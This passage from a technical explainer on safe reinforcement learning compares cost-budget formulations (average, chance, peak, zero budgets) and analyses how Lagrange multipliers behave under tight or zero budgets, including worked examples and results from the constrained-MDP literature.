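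EMCC separates the scattered policy (0.001) from the lingering one (0.025), which the other episode-level measures in the table cannot do. Its value depends on batch size. For the rare-disaster policy it is 0.025 with one episode per batch, the same as for the lingering policy, and about 0.22 with ten. In the experiments, some algorithms collected one episode per training epoch and others 10 or 20, so if a batch is an epoch, their scores are not directly comparable. Eckel and colleagues use EMCC to evaluate training, not as a constraint. Whether a long run is worse than many short ones depends on the hazard. Twenty-five consecutive seconds in a zone with toxic fumes may be worse than 25 separate seconds there, but 25 separate collisions with pedestrians are worse than leaning against one wall for 25 steps.

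A limit can also apply at each step, in one of two forms. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list both among seven common formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The first requires the cost at each step, averaged across episodes, to stay under a threshold. The averaging problem remains, because all three policies have an average cost of about 0.025 at each step and so satisfy a threshold of 0.026. The second requires the cost to stay under the threshold at every step with probability 1. If costs are 0 or 1 and the threshold is below 1, this rules out every violation, so all three policies fail.

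*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost in an episode instead of the sum. If costs measure something like impact force, this can distinguish one hard crash from many light touches, which may have the same total. If costs are only 0 or 1, the highest cost is 1 exactly when the episode contains a violation, so its average over episodes is the probability of a violation. Ganai and colleagues learn this probability for every state, using the fact that it is 1 in an unsafe state and otherwise equals its average over the next states.

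Average budgets remain popular largely because, as Wachi and colleagues explain, cumulative cost has the same mathematical structure as cumulative reward. A chance constraint depends on the whole episode and does not split into a sum over steps. Chen and colleagues derived a way to estimate its gradient, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) generalises the approach. In its basic form, the estimator credits every action in an episode with the same outcome, clean or not, which makes the estimate noisy, so Chen and colleagues developed a second estimator to reduce the noise.

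### From an average to a share of episodes

A designer who wants a chance constraint but has only an average-cost algorithm can choose a budget small enough to guarantee it. The tool is Markov's inequality. For any quantity X that is never negative and any a > 0,

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X] / a

This holds because the cases where X is at least a contribute at least a × P(X ≥ a) to the average, and the other cases cannot reduce it.

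If every violation costs at least 1, Markov's inequality with X as the episodic cost and a = 1 implies that an undiscounted budget of δ allows violations in at most a fraction δ of episodes. The earlier budget of 0.01 came from this rule.

With discounting, a violation at step t adds at least γ^t to the cost. If T is the last step, an episode with a violation has a discounted cost of at least γ^T, and Markov's inequality gives

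P(any violation) ≤ J_C(π) / γ^T

The discounted budget that guarantees δ is therefore δγ^T. For a 1,000-step episode with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it is about 4.4 × 10⁻⁷. The converted budget of 2.5 is almost six million times larger.

Paternain and colleagues prove equivalent bounds, stated in terms of the time the agent spends in a safe set. Their discounted guarantee holds only up to a chosen time T and cannot extend to a task that never ends. A policy certain to violate once, at step t, has a discounted cost of γ^t, which is below any positive budget if t is large enough. So no positive discounted budget limits the probability of ever violating.

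These budgets are safe but often far too strict. The discounted budget of δγ^T is needed only if violations come at the last step. If they all came at the first step, it would allow them in 4 episodes out of 10 million instead of one in 100, which is about 23,000 times stricter than necessary. The undiscounted budget is too strict by a factor equal to the average cost of an episode with a violation, which is 25 for the lingering policy and 1,000 for the rare-disaster one. To ensure that the undiscounted problem has a solution, Paternain and colleagues assume that some policy has violations in at most a fraction δ/(T + 1) of episodes, or one in 100,000 for 1,000 steps and δ = 0.01.

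Replacing a chance constraint with a stricter average budget that guarantees it can lower the best achievable reward, and Chen and colleagues bound the reduction. When cost is the fraction of steps in violation, the reduction is at most λδT/(T + 1), where λ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the average budget.

A longer version of the shortcut problem, with the same two rewards, episodes of 1,000 steps, and δ = 0.01, shows how tight the bound is. Under the chance constraint, the agent takes the shortcut in 1% of episodes and earns 0.505 on average. If the shortcut is in violation for 25 steps, the average budget allows it in only 0.04% of episodes, for a reward of 0.5002. The difference is 0.0048, while the bound allows up to 0.2. If the shortcut is in violation for all 1,000 steps, the difference is 0.004995, exactly the bound. The loss is small in absolute terms because δ is small,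 but the agent gives up almost all of the extra reward that the chance constraint permits.

### Specification or tuning parameter

Some researchers reject positive budgets for safety tasks. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a positive budget conflates what the system must do with a tuning parameter that engineers adjust until training works. When any cost represents a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person, they see no meaningful "acceptable" amount. A budget of 25 then cannot describe the requirement, and its value depends on what trains well in each environment. They argue that a budget of zero expresses the requirement directly and gives algorithm designers a clear target.

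One experiment trained ten existing algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 0 and again with a budget of 15. On easier tasks, such as Car Circle and the velocity tasks, the larger budget made the algorithms much less safe without substantially increasing reward. On harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell. This is good evidence that a budget of 15 is a poor substitute for a budget of 0 when violations should never happen. It does not show that a budget derived from a stated risk would be a poor choice, because 15 was not derived that way.

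Wagner and colleagues also report the safety probability, the share of episodes with no violation at all, and in their results average cost predicts it poorly. On Point Goal, TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 17 and a safety probability of 79%, while their own method had an average cost of 18 and a safety probability of 68%. Both averages are within the customary budget of 25, but 21% and 32% of episodes, respectively, contained violations. Across tasks, a lower average cost can even come with a lower safety probability. TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 6.3 and a safety probability of 33% on Swimmer Velocity, compared with 18 and 81% on Car Circle.

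Wagner and colleagues concede one limit to the argument, which is that a positive budget is appropriate for resource consumption or wear and tear, where some cost is normal. Their example is a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. Even in these cases, average cost may not be the right quantity to limit. An average budget fits wheel wear because the wear adds up over many episodes and maintenance can be planned to allow for variation between them. But a battery has a fixed capacity in each mission, so a robot that uses twice the charge on one trip is stranded even if it saved charge on the trip before. It needs a limit on the total cost of every episode, which Wachi and colleagues list as a separate formulation.

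Many safety requirements also allow some probability of failure. Mestres and colleagues limit the probability of a collision during an episode, and policies trained with their method ran on a physical humanoid robot and small drone. Chen and colleagues would ideally like every possible trajectory to be safe, but they consider this ambitious and require safety only with high probability. Ganai and colleagues point out that in a random environment, even the best policy may have some probability of entering an unsafe state from much of the state space, so a strict yes-or-no definition of safety would be too conservative and impractical. For example, if a gust of wind can always push a drone into a wall, the drone cannot fly at all under a requirement of zero collisions.

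For such systems, the specification should state the tolerated probability, and a designer can defend it as an engineer defends a failure rate. The criticism is strongest against budgets like 25 that nobody derived from a risk. It also applies partly to the unit, since an average sum of costs is a poor way to express a limit on the probability of an accident.

Setting the budget to zero does not remove the need for tuning either. Wagner and colleagues' method has a parameter, the safety bias, that sets what fraction of the largest available cost reduction each update must achieve. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 produced safer policies with less reward, in a nearly linear tradeoff. Designers still choose how much safety to trade for reward, but the choice is explicit and the stated budget stays at zero. One value, 0.75, worked on all their tasks, whereas designers often have to adjust a positive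 budget for each task.

### Zero expected cost means zero violations

A zero budget avoids the averaging problem, because costs are never negative and so nothing can offset a violation. If the expected cost is 0, Markov's inequality gives P(cost ≥ ε) ≤ 0/ε = 0 for any ε > 0, so the probability of any positive cost is zero. Conversely, a policy that never violates has an expected cost of 0. Discounting does not change this, since every weight γ^t is positive. Ganai and colleagues prove that the expected discounted cost from a state is zero if and only if the policy stays safe from there on.

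The result also means that the choice of measure doesn't matter at a budget of zero. For non-negative costs, an expected cost of zero, a chance constraint with δ = 0, a CVaR of zero and a longest run that is always zero all describe the same policies. In Chen and colleagues' bound, the gap between the chance constraint and the average budget is zero at δ = 0. With any positive limit, however small, the measures no longer describe the same policies.

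The equivalence holds only if costs are never negative. Otherwise, a violation with a cost of 1 and a credit of −1 average to zero. Costs can become negative by accident when software normalises them, an option that SafePO offers. Dividing all costs by a positive constant doesn't change what a budget of zero means, though it changes what a budget of 25 means. Subtracting the average cost would make some costs negative and break the equivalence. The cost must also be positive for every event the designer wants to prevent, since a zero budget does nothing about a hazard that the cost function leaves out.

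Nobody can confirm by testing that a policy's expected cost is exactly zero. Suppose a policy violates in a share p of episodes. The probability that n independent test episodes are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Values of p for which this probability is below 5% are implausible after n clean episodes, which leaves an upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

At 95% confidence, a policy that has run 50 clean episodes, meaning episodes with no violations, could still violate in nearly 6% of episodes. Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence takes 299 clean episodes. Both bounds apply only if the test conditions match those of deployment.

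A positive budget is also hard to verify when the cost is concentrated in rare episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that expected cost is an average over infinitely many episodes, so experiments can only estimate it from a finite number. The rare-disaster policy would incur no cost in 28% of 50-episode tests, and Wagner and colleagues report costs and rewards averaged over the last 50 episodes of training. To show that fewer than one episode in a million contains a violation, a designer would need about three million episodes without one. At 1,000 steps each, that is three billion steps, 150 times as many as Wagner and colleagues used to train each policy.

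## Tight, zero and infeasible budgets, and how large the right multiplier is

How hard a budget is to meet depends on the least costly policy available. The minimum attainable cost, C_min, is the lowest expected cost that any policy under consideration can reach. A policy's slack is d − J_C(π), the part of the budget that it does not use, and the most slack that any policy can have is

ζ = d − C_min

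The budget is infeasible if ζ is negative and tight if ζ is positive but small. If the budget is zero and costs are non-negative, ζ is at most 0, so the budget is either infeasible or feasible with no slack.

### Why a budget can be infeasible

Sometimes no policy can meet the budget, however well it is trained. If falling boxes hit one robot in ten on the detour, and each hit costs 1, the detour has an expected cost of 0.1 and every budget below 0.1 is infeasible.

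In other cases a compliant policy exists, but the networks being trained cannot represent it. A network that picks among discrete actions usually ends in a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each action and divides by the total, so no action has a probability of exactly zero. A softmax policy therefore can't meet a zero budget, however unlikely it makes the shortcut. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, and at each step one of the two available actions costs 1. To get an expected episodic cost of 0.01, the policy must take the costly action with probability 1 in 100,000 at each step, which requires a gap of about 11.5 between the two scores.

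For continuous actions, the policy usually samples from a Gaussian whose mean the network outputs. Suppose a steering command is safe only within 1 unit of the centre, and the standard deviation is 0.5. Even a perfectly centred policy leaves the safe range on 4.55% of steps, so its expected cost over a 1,000-step episode is 45.5, and a budget of 25 is infeasible. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the cost drops to about 0.06. This may be part of why Gronauer found it crucial to reduce exploration noise to zero during training.

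A budget can also be infeasible because some starting states make a cost unavoidable. Suppose a car starts 2% of its episodes too close to a wall to brake in time, and each crash has a cost of 1. Then C_min is at least 0.02, even if the car can avoid crashing in every other episode. A budget of 0.05 may still be feasible because it limits only the average cost, but a budget of zero is not. The designer can change the starting positions or write a requirement that treats such states separately, but reducing noise will not help.

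### A bound from one policy with slack

In these terms, Slater's condition is ζ > 0. It limits how large the right multiplier can be. Let π̄ be any policy with slack ξ > 0. With no duality gap, no policy can push the Lagrangian at λ* above V(d), the best reward under the budget, so

J_R(π̄) + λ* ξ ≤ V(d)

Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (V(d) − J_R(π̄)) / ξ

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) states the bound in this form, where the policy with slack is a language model that refuses to give any answer that might be unsafe. A lemma in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) extends the bound to multipliers that are nearly right. If the upper bound on reward that a multiplier gives is within e of the lowest such bound, the multiplier satisfies the same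 inequality with e added to the numerator.

On a plot of best reward against budget, the right-hand side is the slope of the line from the point for π̄ to the point for the budget d. The curve is concave, so its slope at d is no steeper than that line. In the shortcut problem the curve is a straight line, so the bound is exact. With d = 0.2 and the detour as π̄, the bound is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.2 = 0.5.

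Theory papers often replace the numerator with the largest possible reward difference. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) uses H/ξ for episodes of H steps with slack ξ. For a 1,000-step episode, this upper limit is 1,000 at a slack of 1 and 100,000 at a slack of 0.01. It can rise while λ* stays the same, because the actual reward difference often shrinks along with the slack.

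### Three budgets worked through

At d = 0, the Lagrangian of the shortcut problem is 0.5 + p(0.5 − λ). Its maximum over p is 0.5 for any λ of 0.5 or more, and this is also the best reward the budget allows, so all of these multipliers are right. In one respect the zero budget is easier than a budget of 0.2. At λ = 1 the agent's only best response is the detour, which is the correct policy, whereas at d = 0.2 the one right multiplier makes every p equally good for the agent.

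The multiplier does grow in a problem where the first bit of risk is worth the most. Let the agent choose a speed a between 0 and 1, with reward √a and cost a. Choosing speeds at random does not help, because the square root is concave, so the best policy under a budget d ≤ 1 is a = d and V(d) = √d. For a given λ of at least 0.5, the best response is a = 1/(4λ²), and the Lagrangian is then 1/(4λ) + λd. This is lowest at

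λ* = 1 / (2√d)

The table compares the two problems. The bound for the speed problem uses standing still (a = 0) as the policy with slack, and the crude bound assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Budget | Right multiplier, shortcut | Right multiplier, speed | Bound, speed | Crude bound, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 10,000 |
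| 0 | 0.5 or more | none | none | none |

In the speed problem at d = 0, the upper bound 1/(4λ) approaches the best reward, 0, as λ grows, so there is no duality gap. But the bound never reaches 0, so no finite multiplier is right. At λ = 50 the agent still moves, and its speed and cost are both 0.0001.

With d = −0.1, no multiplier works in either problem. Once λ is above 0.5, the maximum of the shortcut problem's Lagrangian is 0.5 − 0.1λ, which falls without limit as λ grows. The same thing happens under a zero budget with the boxes that hit one robot in ten on the detour. Every policy is over budget by at least 0.1, so no multiplier is high enough and the update rule keeps raising it.

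### Why finite problems have a finite multiplier

If a problem has finitely many states and actions, the right multiplier at the smallest feasible budget is finite, as in the shortcut problem. This follows from writing the problem as a linear program over visit frequencies, which is part of the theory in Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The program's constraints require the starting frequencies to match the starting distribution, the flow into each state to equal the flow out, and the total cost to stay within d.

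The possible frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the rewards of the safe policies also form a polytope, provided every randomised policy is allowed. On a plot of reward against cost, the policies fill a polygon whose corners are deterministic policies. V(d) runs along the polygon's upper edge, so it has finitely many straight pieces and its steepest slope is finite. Linear programs also do not need Slater's condition, because if a linear program has a best solution, so does its dual. The smallest right multiplier at a budget of C_min is the slope of the first piece of V(d).

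That slope can still be very large. Suppose the shortcut problem has a third route, past a shelf, with a reward of 1 and a collision in one episode in 10,000. Compared with the detour, it gains 0.5 of reward for 0.0001 of expected cost, so a zero budget needs a multiplier of at least 5,000. At λ = 1,000 the agent would take this route, because the penalty is only 0.1. Zero budgets therefore need the largest multipliers when the remaining violations are rare and add a lot of reward.

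A finer set of actions has a similar effect. If the agent in the speed problem can choose only multiples of 1/n, the slope from standing still to the slowest nonzero speed is √n. The smallest right multiplier at a zero budget is therefore 10 when n = 100 and 100 when n = 10,000, and it grows without bound as the grid approaches a continuous range.

Most simulated robots have continuous actions and noisy policies, so the multiplier can grow faster as the budget shrinks than it does in the speed problem. Suppose a robot passes a hazard, its distance from the edge has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and it loses 1 unit of reward for each unit of distance it aims to keep. To limit the chance of entering the hazard to 1%, it must aim 2.33 units away, and the right multiplier is about 37. For a limit of 0.01%, it must aim 3.72 units away, and the right multiplier is about 2,500.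 The robot can't meet a zero budget at any distance, because Gaussian noise always leaves some chance of entering the hazard.

### What the zero-duality-gap theorem assumes

The bound on the multiplier relies on there being no duality gap. To rule out a gap, Paternain and colleagues assume that Slater's condition holds, that rewards and costs are bounded, and that the agent may use any randomised policy.

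Restricting the policies can create a duality gap even when there is plenty of slack. If the agent in the shortcut problem may not randomise, a budget of 0.2 forces it to take the detour and earn 0.5, but the lowest upper bound from the Lagrangian is still 0.6. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) explicitly requires the visit frequencies that the policies can produce to form a convex set. Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2022), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that strong duality is lacking for general parametrised policies, such as neural networks, so they needed a separate analysis.

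Paternain and colleagues' result for neural networks also depends on slack. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the remaining gap is at most

(B₀ + λ_ε B) ε / (1 − γ)

B₀ and B are the largest reward and cost per step, and λ_ε is the right multiplier for a budget reduced by Bε/(1 − γ). With B = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the reduction is 0.1 in discounted cost. If the original budget has less slack than that, the reduced budget is infeasible, λ_ε is infinite, and the bound is useless. When the original budget is zero and costs are non-negative, the reduced budget is always infeasible. The paper also acknowledges that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot match every policy.

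Paternain and colleagues illustrated the effect of a limited policy class in a small experiment. An agent on a grid could reach its goal over a safe bridge or a shorter unsafe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they made groups of neighbouring squares share action probabilities, the gap increased with group size, and with very large groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

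### Exact penalties

If λ* is finite, a designer can replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty on the excess cost and maximise

J_R(π) − κ max(0, J_C(π) − d)

The penalty is exact if some finite κ gives the penalized problem the same best policies as the constrained problem. Any κ above λ* does this. In the shortcut problem with d = 0.2 and κ = 1, the objective rises by 0.5 per unit of p up to 0.2 and falls by 0.5 per unit after that, so the best p is 0.2. No multiplier makes this policy the unique optimum of the Lagrangian. With κ = 0.4, the objective keeps rising past 0.2, and the agent always takes the shortcut.

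At a zero budget with non-negative costs, the excess cost is the cost itself, so an exact penalty subtracts cost from reward at a fixed rate. That rate has to exceed 0.5 in the shortcut problem, and 5,000 if the route past the shelf exists. In the speed problem, no rate is high enough. So a designer who picks a zero budget to avoid guessing a penalty rate still depends on how large that rate would have to be.

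Dai, Ji and colleagues point out in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that P3O, an existing algorithm of this type, needs a penalty factor larger than the optimal multiplier. Nobody knows that multiplier in advance, and larger factors increase estimation errors. A squared penalty on the excess hardly penalises tiny violations, so in the shortcut problem it allows some excess at every finite factor.

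Dai and colleagues combine a squared penalty, weighted by a factor σ, with a multiplier whose step size is also σ. In the shortcut problem with d = 0.2, σ = 10 and λ = 0, the best response is p = 0.25. The multiplier then rises by 10 × 0.05 to 0.5, and the next best response is exactly 0.2. They prove that a finite σ is enough for the method's solutions to match those of the constrained problem it solves at each policy update. In their main comparison, with budgets from 3 to about 103, the method's average cost stayed within budget on all eight tasks. The comparison did not test a budget of zero.

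### Slack in the guarantees of theory papers

Many papers on constrained reinforcement learning assume Slater's condition, that a strictly feasible policy exists, in their proofs and usually call it mild. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) argues that designers usually know such a policy already. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, give the example of doing nothing. Doing nothing leaves slack under a budget of 25 but none under a budget of zero, so the assumption is mild only for budgets like those benchmarks use.

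Slack often enters an algorithm as a cap on the multiplier. Bai and colleagues cap it at 2/((1 − γ)ξ), which at γ = 0.99 is 200 for a slack of 1 and 20,000 for a slack of 0.01. An argument in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows why a cap has to be this large. Scale rewards so that the total rewards of any two policies differ by at most 1, and let the agent respond perfectly to a multiplier at its cap Y. Comparing its policy π with a policy that has slack ξ gives

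Y (J_C(π) − d) ≤ 1 − Yξ

If Yξ is at least 1, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so π stays within the budget, apart from estimation errors. If Yξ is below 1, the argument doesn't rule out a violation. With no slack, ξ is zero, so no finite cap Y can bring Yξ up to 1.

Slack also affects how much data an agent needs. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, studied problems with S states and A actions in which the agent can query a simulator from any state. They compared two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may exceed the budget by ε and lose ε of reward. Under strict feasibility, it may lose ε of reward but may not exceed the budget at all. Up to logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples needed are

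relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²)

They also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do better on either goal. At γ = 0.99, strict feasibility takes about 100 times as many samples as relaxed feasibility when ζ is 10, and 10,000 times as many when ζ is 1. This is because the reward curve is steep when slack is small, so a tiny error in estimating cost can make the best policy look infeasible, and the replacement may earn far less. The number of samples needed just to estimate ζ to within a factor of two grows as 1/ζ².

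The relaxed count does not contain ζ because Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm creates its own slack by loosening the budget slightly inside its learned model. The algorithm's cap on the multiplier depends on ε instead of ζ. If a zero budget is feasible and the designer would accept a cost of ε, the designer is solving the easier problem.

Two later papers found that strict feasibility also needs samples in proportion to 1/ζ² in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers agents that learn by running whole episodes instead of querying a simulator, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers tasks that never end. For problems with several budgets, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the slack as the smallest margin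 across all constraints, for the policy that makes this margin largest, so one zero budget among ten removes the slack from the whole problem.

Staying within the budget in every training episode is harder still. Li, Shu and colleagues, and Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, both assume that the agent starts out knowing a strictly safe policy and its costs. The slack between that policy's cost and the budget lets the agent explore. For example, if the safe policy has a cost of 0, an unfamiliar policy might have a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.2, the agent can try the unfamiliar policy in one episode out of five, but with a budget of zero it can never try that policy.

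*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that doesn't need Slater's condition. When the constraints follow a fixed distribution, its regret and total violation both grow roughly as √T over T episodes, even if no policy has slack. Regret is the total reward lost relative to the best compliant policy, and safe episodes don't cancel unsafe ones in the violation total. An earlier algorithm achieved the smaller of √T/ρ² and T^(3/4), where ρ is the slack. Ignoring constants, √T/ρ² is the smaller over 10,000 episodes only if ρ exceeds about 0.32. The new algorithm uses no multiplier. It estimates the costs and the environment's dynamics, then chooses among the policies that could still be compliant given the uncertainty in those estimates.

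Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, keep the multiplier and add a regularising term to its update. This term pushes the multiplier down, as slack in the constraint normally would. Their guarantees cover convex problems, and those of Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues cover finite sets of states and actions, so neither result extends directly to neural network policies.

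Slack still matters despite these results. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than √T has regret of at least order √T/ρ on some problems. An agent can learn without slack if it may keep violating the constraint at a declining rate. If it is allowed almost no violations during training, it loses more reward as the slack shrinks.

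## Why the multiplier keeps growing

A finite multiplier can be enough to enforce a zero budget. In the shortcut problem, for example, any value of 0.5 or more works. But the update rule raises λ whenever training produces any cost, even after λ reaches such a value, and at a zero budget it never lowers λ.

### A running sum that cannot fall

Write J_k for the cost measured at update k. As long as λ stays above zero, K updates of the rule give

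λ_K = λ_0 + η [ (J_1 − d) + (J_2 − d) + … + (J_K − d) ]

The multiplier is therefore its starting value plus η times the total excess cost so far. Suppose η is 0.01, the budget is 25, and an early policy has a cost of 100. That update adds 0.75 to λ, and three later updates with no cost bring λ back down by the same amount. Under a zero budget, the same early policy adds 1 to λ, and later updates with no cost leave λ unchanged. The final λ then depends only on the total cost incurred during training, so a violation in the first epoch raises it as much as an equal violation in the last.

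Wagner and colleagues point out that multipliers can only increase under a zero limit, and conclude that performance becomes highly sensitive to the starting value. Starting too low can permit unsafe behaviour until violations gradually raise the multiplier. Starting too high is more serious because the multiplier cannot come back down, which can leave the policy over-conservative for the rest of training.

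A PID controller like the one Stooke and colleagues proposed is a partial exception. Its multiplier is a weighted sum of the current excess cost, the running sum of past excess, and the latest increase in cost. At a zero budget, the first and third terms shrink when cost falls, so the multiplier can fall too. The running sum cannot fall, so it sets a floor under the multiplier.

The sum also makes λ useful for diagnosis. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove that the average excess cost over K updates is at most

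(λ_K − λ_0) / (ηK)

At a zero budget, the total increase in λ equals η times the sum of the costs measured at each update. If λ grows more slowly than linearly, the average cost tends to zero. If λ keeps rising linearly, its slope divided by η is the cost that training has failed to remove. This result does not limit how many episodes contain violations.

### How fast it grows

How fast λ grows depends on how quickly the policy stops violating the constraint. The following calculation, which does not come from the literature, applies the update rule to the shortcut problem at d = 0, with steps small enough to treat training as continuous in time t.

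Let the policy have one adjustable score x and take the shortcut with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is a softmax over two actions with the detour's score fixed at 0. Measure time so that the policy's learning rate is 1, which makes η the multiplier's step size relative to the policy's. Start at λ = 0.5 and p = p₀, and write m = λ − 0.5 for the growth since then. The agent's objective is 0.5 − pm, and the multiplier follows

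dm/dt = ηp

With the ordinary policy gradient, x changes at the rate −m p(1 − p), so

dp/dt = −m p² (1 − p)²

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time, and integrating the result gives

m² = 2η [F(p₀) − F(p)], where F(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p)

As p approaches zero, F(p) falls without limit, so m grows without limit. For small p, m² is roughly 2η ln(1/p). At the same time, 1/p increases at a rate of about m, so ln(1/p) grows roughly as ln t. Together these give

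λ ≈ 0.5 + √(2η ln t)

The multiplier never stops growing, but it grows extremely slowly. It keeps growing because the softmax gradient shrinks along with p, so the policy removes its last violations more and more slowly.

The natural gradient corrects for this by rescaling each step according to how much it changes the action probabilities. CPO and TRPO take steps in this direction, though they fix the length separately. Now x changes at the rate −m, and the same method gives

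m² = 2η ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

As p goes to zero, λ levels off at 0.5 + √(2η ln(1/(1 − p₀))), which is about 0.62 when η = 0.01 and p₀ = 0.5. The chance of taking the shortcut falls exponentially, so the total constraint cost accumulated during training is finite, which keeps the multiplier finite too.

In a third case, exploration noise keeps the cost from dropping below some floor. If the cost stays at a floor of 0.01, each update adds η × 0.01 to λ, which grows linearly without bound. Every policy that the training procedure can produce exceeds the budget by at least 0.01.

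The speed problem, where the reward is √a and the cost is a, falls in between. No finite multiplier is right at a zero budget, so λ must diverge even if the agent responds perfectly to every value. The best response has cost 1/(4λ²), so λ³ grows by 0.75η per unit of time. The table compares the four cases for η = 0.01, starting from λ = 0.5.

| Case at a zero budget | Growth of λ | λ at t = 1,000 | λ at t = 1,000,000 |
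|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, natural gradient, p₀ = 0.5 | levels off | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Shortcut, ordinary gradient, p₀ = 0.5 | √(ln t) | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| Speed, perfect responses | cube root of t | 2.0 | 19.6 |
| Cost stuck at 0.01 | straight line | 0.6 | 100.5 |

Dividing the objective by 1 + λ, as PPO-Lagrangian does, makes the policy change more slowly, so λ climbs further. In the shortcut problem, λ then levels off at about 0.65 instead of 0.62 with the natural gradient, and reaches about 1.24 instead of 1.03 at t = 1,000,000 with the ordinary gradient.

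This growth doesn't improve the best policy in the shortcut problem, since a multiplier of 0.5 was already enough. It does little harm in the first two cases, but in the last, the reward's share of the weight eventually falls to about 1%.

Robot experiments probably resemble the last case most. Wagner and colleagues trained baselines with Gaussian policies that have the same variance in every state, and this noise can cause violations that a less noisy policy would avoid. With the limit set to 0, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost at the end of training ranged from 2.9 to 54 across the seven tasks, so λ was still rising in at least some runs of each task.

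### A thousand epochs in SafePO

SafePO updates λ with Adam, which divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. A steady excess cost of any size therefore raises λ by the learning rate, 0.035, every epoch.

Wagner and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs of 20,000 steps with SafePO's default settings and a limit of 0. A multiplier that starts at 0.001 and rises by 0.035 every epoch ends at about 35, which gives reward a weight of 1/36, or about 3%.

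Steady costs produce the figure of 35, and falling costs lead to a lower value. Suppose the episodic cost is 50 for the first 100 epochs and 1 for the other 900. Adam's average of squared gradients stays high long after the cost drops, so the later steps are small. With Adam's usual averaging rates, λ ends near 5.5, and reward keeps about 15% of the weight. The plain rule with a step size of 0.035 would take λ past 200.

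When violations are rare from the start, Adam raises λ much more than the plain rule does. Suppose a policy commits one violation, with a cost of 1, in one episode out of 100 throughout training. With 20 episodes per epoch, most epochs have no cost. Over 1,000 epochs, the plain rule would add 0.35 to λ, while Adam would add roughly 15 because it rescales the small gradients to a normal step size. Under Adam, the reward signal would shrink to about a sixteenth of its original size, even though this policy is already much safer than most of those in the benchmark results.

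Because Adam has momentum, λ also rises by another 0.3 or so over the few dozen epochs after a steady cost suddenly drops to exactly zero. At a budget of 25, Adam can correct this overshoot by lowering λ by up to 0.035 per epoch, but at a budget of zero λ never comes down, so any excess weight on cost is permanent.

With Adam, the slope of λ no longer measures the remaining cost either, because Adam's steps do not scale with the violation. A designer who uses Adam has to look at the cost itself.

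### Growth that buys no safety

A larger multiplier makes a policy safer only if the policy update contains information about which actions cause cost. Shmueli and Shperberg show what happens when that information is missing. They train teams of agents mostly inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts rewards and costs, but update the multiplier from the costs of real episodes.

The counterexample has one step, two actions and a budget of zero. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. The training data never included the unsafe event, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. A predicted cost of 0 multiplied by any λ is still 0, so the agent always prefers the unsafe action. Each real episode has a cost of 1, so λ rises by one full step per update forever, but the policy never changes. The real costs show that the agent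 is violating the constraint, but not how to improve the policy.

The example is extreme because the model has no information about which actions lead to violations. An ordinary cost critic can come close to this when violations are rare, since a batch without any contains almost no such information. Wagner and colleagues suspect that sparse cost signals and noisy gradients partly explain why no method they tested was nearly perfectly safe on the harder tasks.

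Dividing by 1 + λ does more harm when the cost estimates don't distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. In the counterexample, the signal in favour of the unsafe action shrinks to 1/(1 + λ), so the agent learns ever more slowly and never learns to choose the safe action. If the cost estimates contain random errors instead of exact zeros, a large λ gives those errors nearly all the weight. Standardising the cost advantages, a common step that rescales them to a standard deviation of 1, magnifies the errors further when the true differences are tiny.

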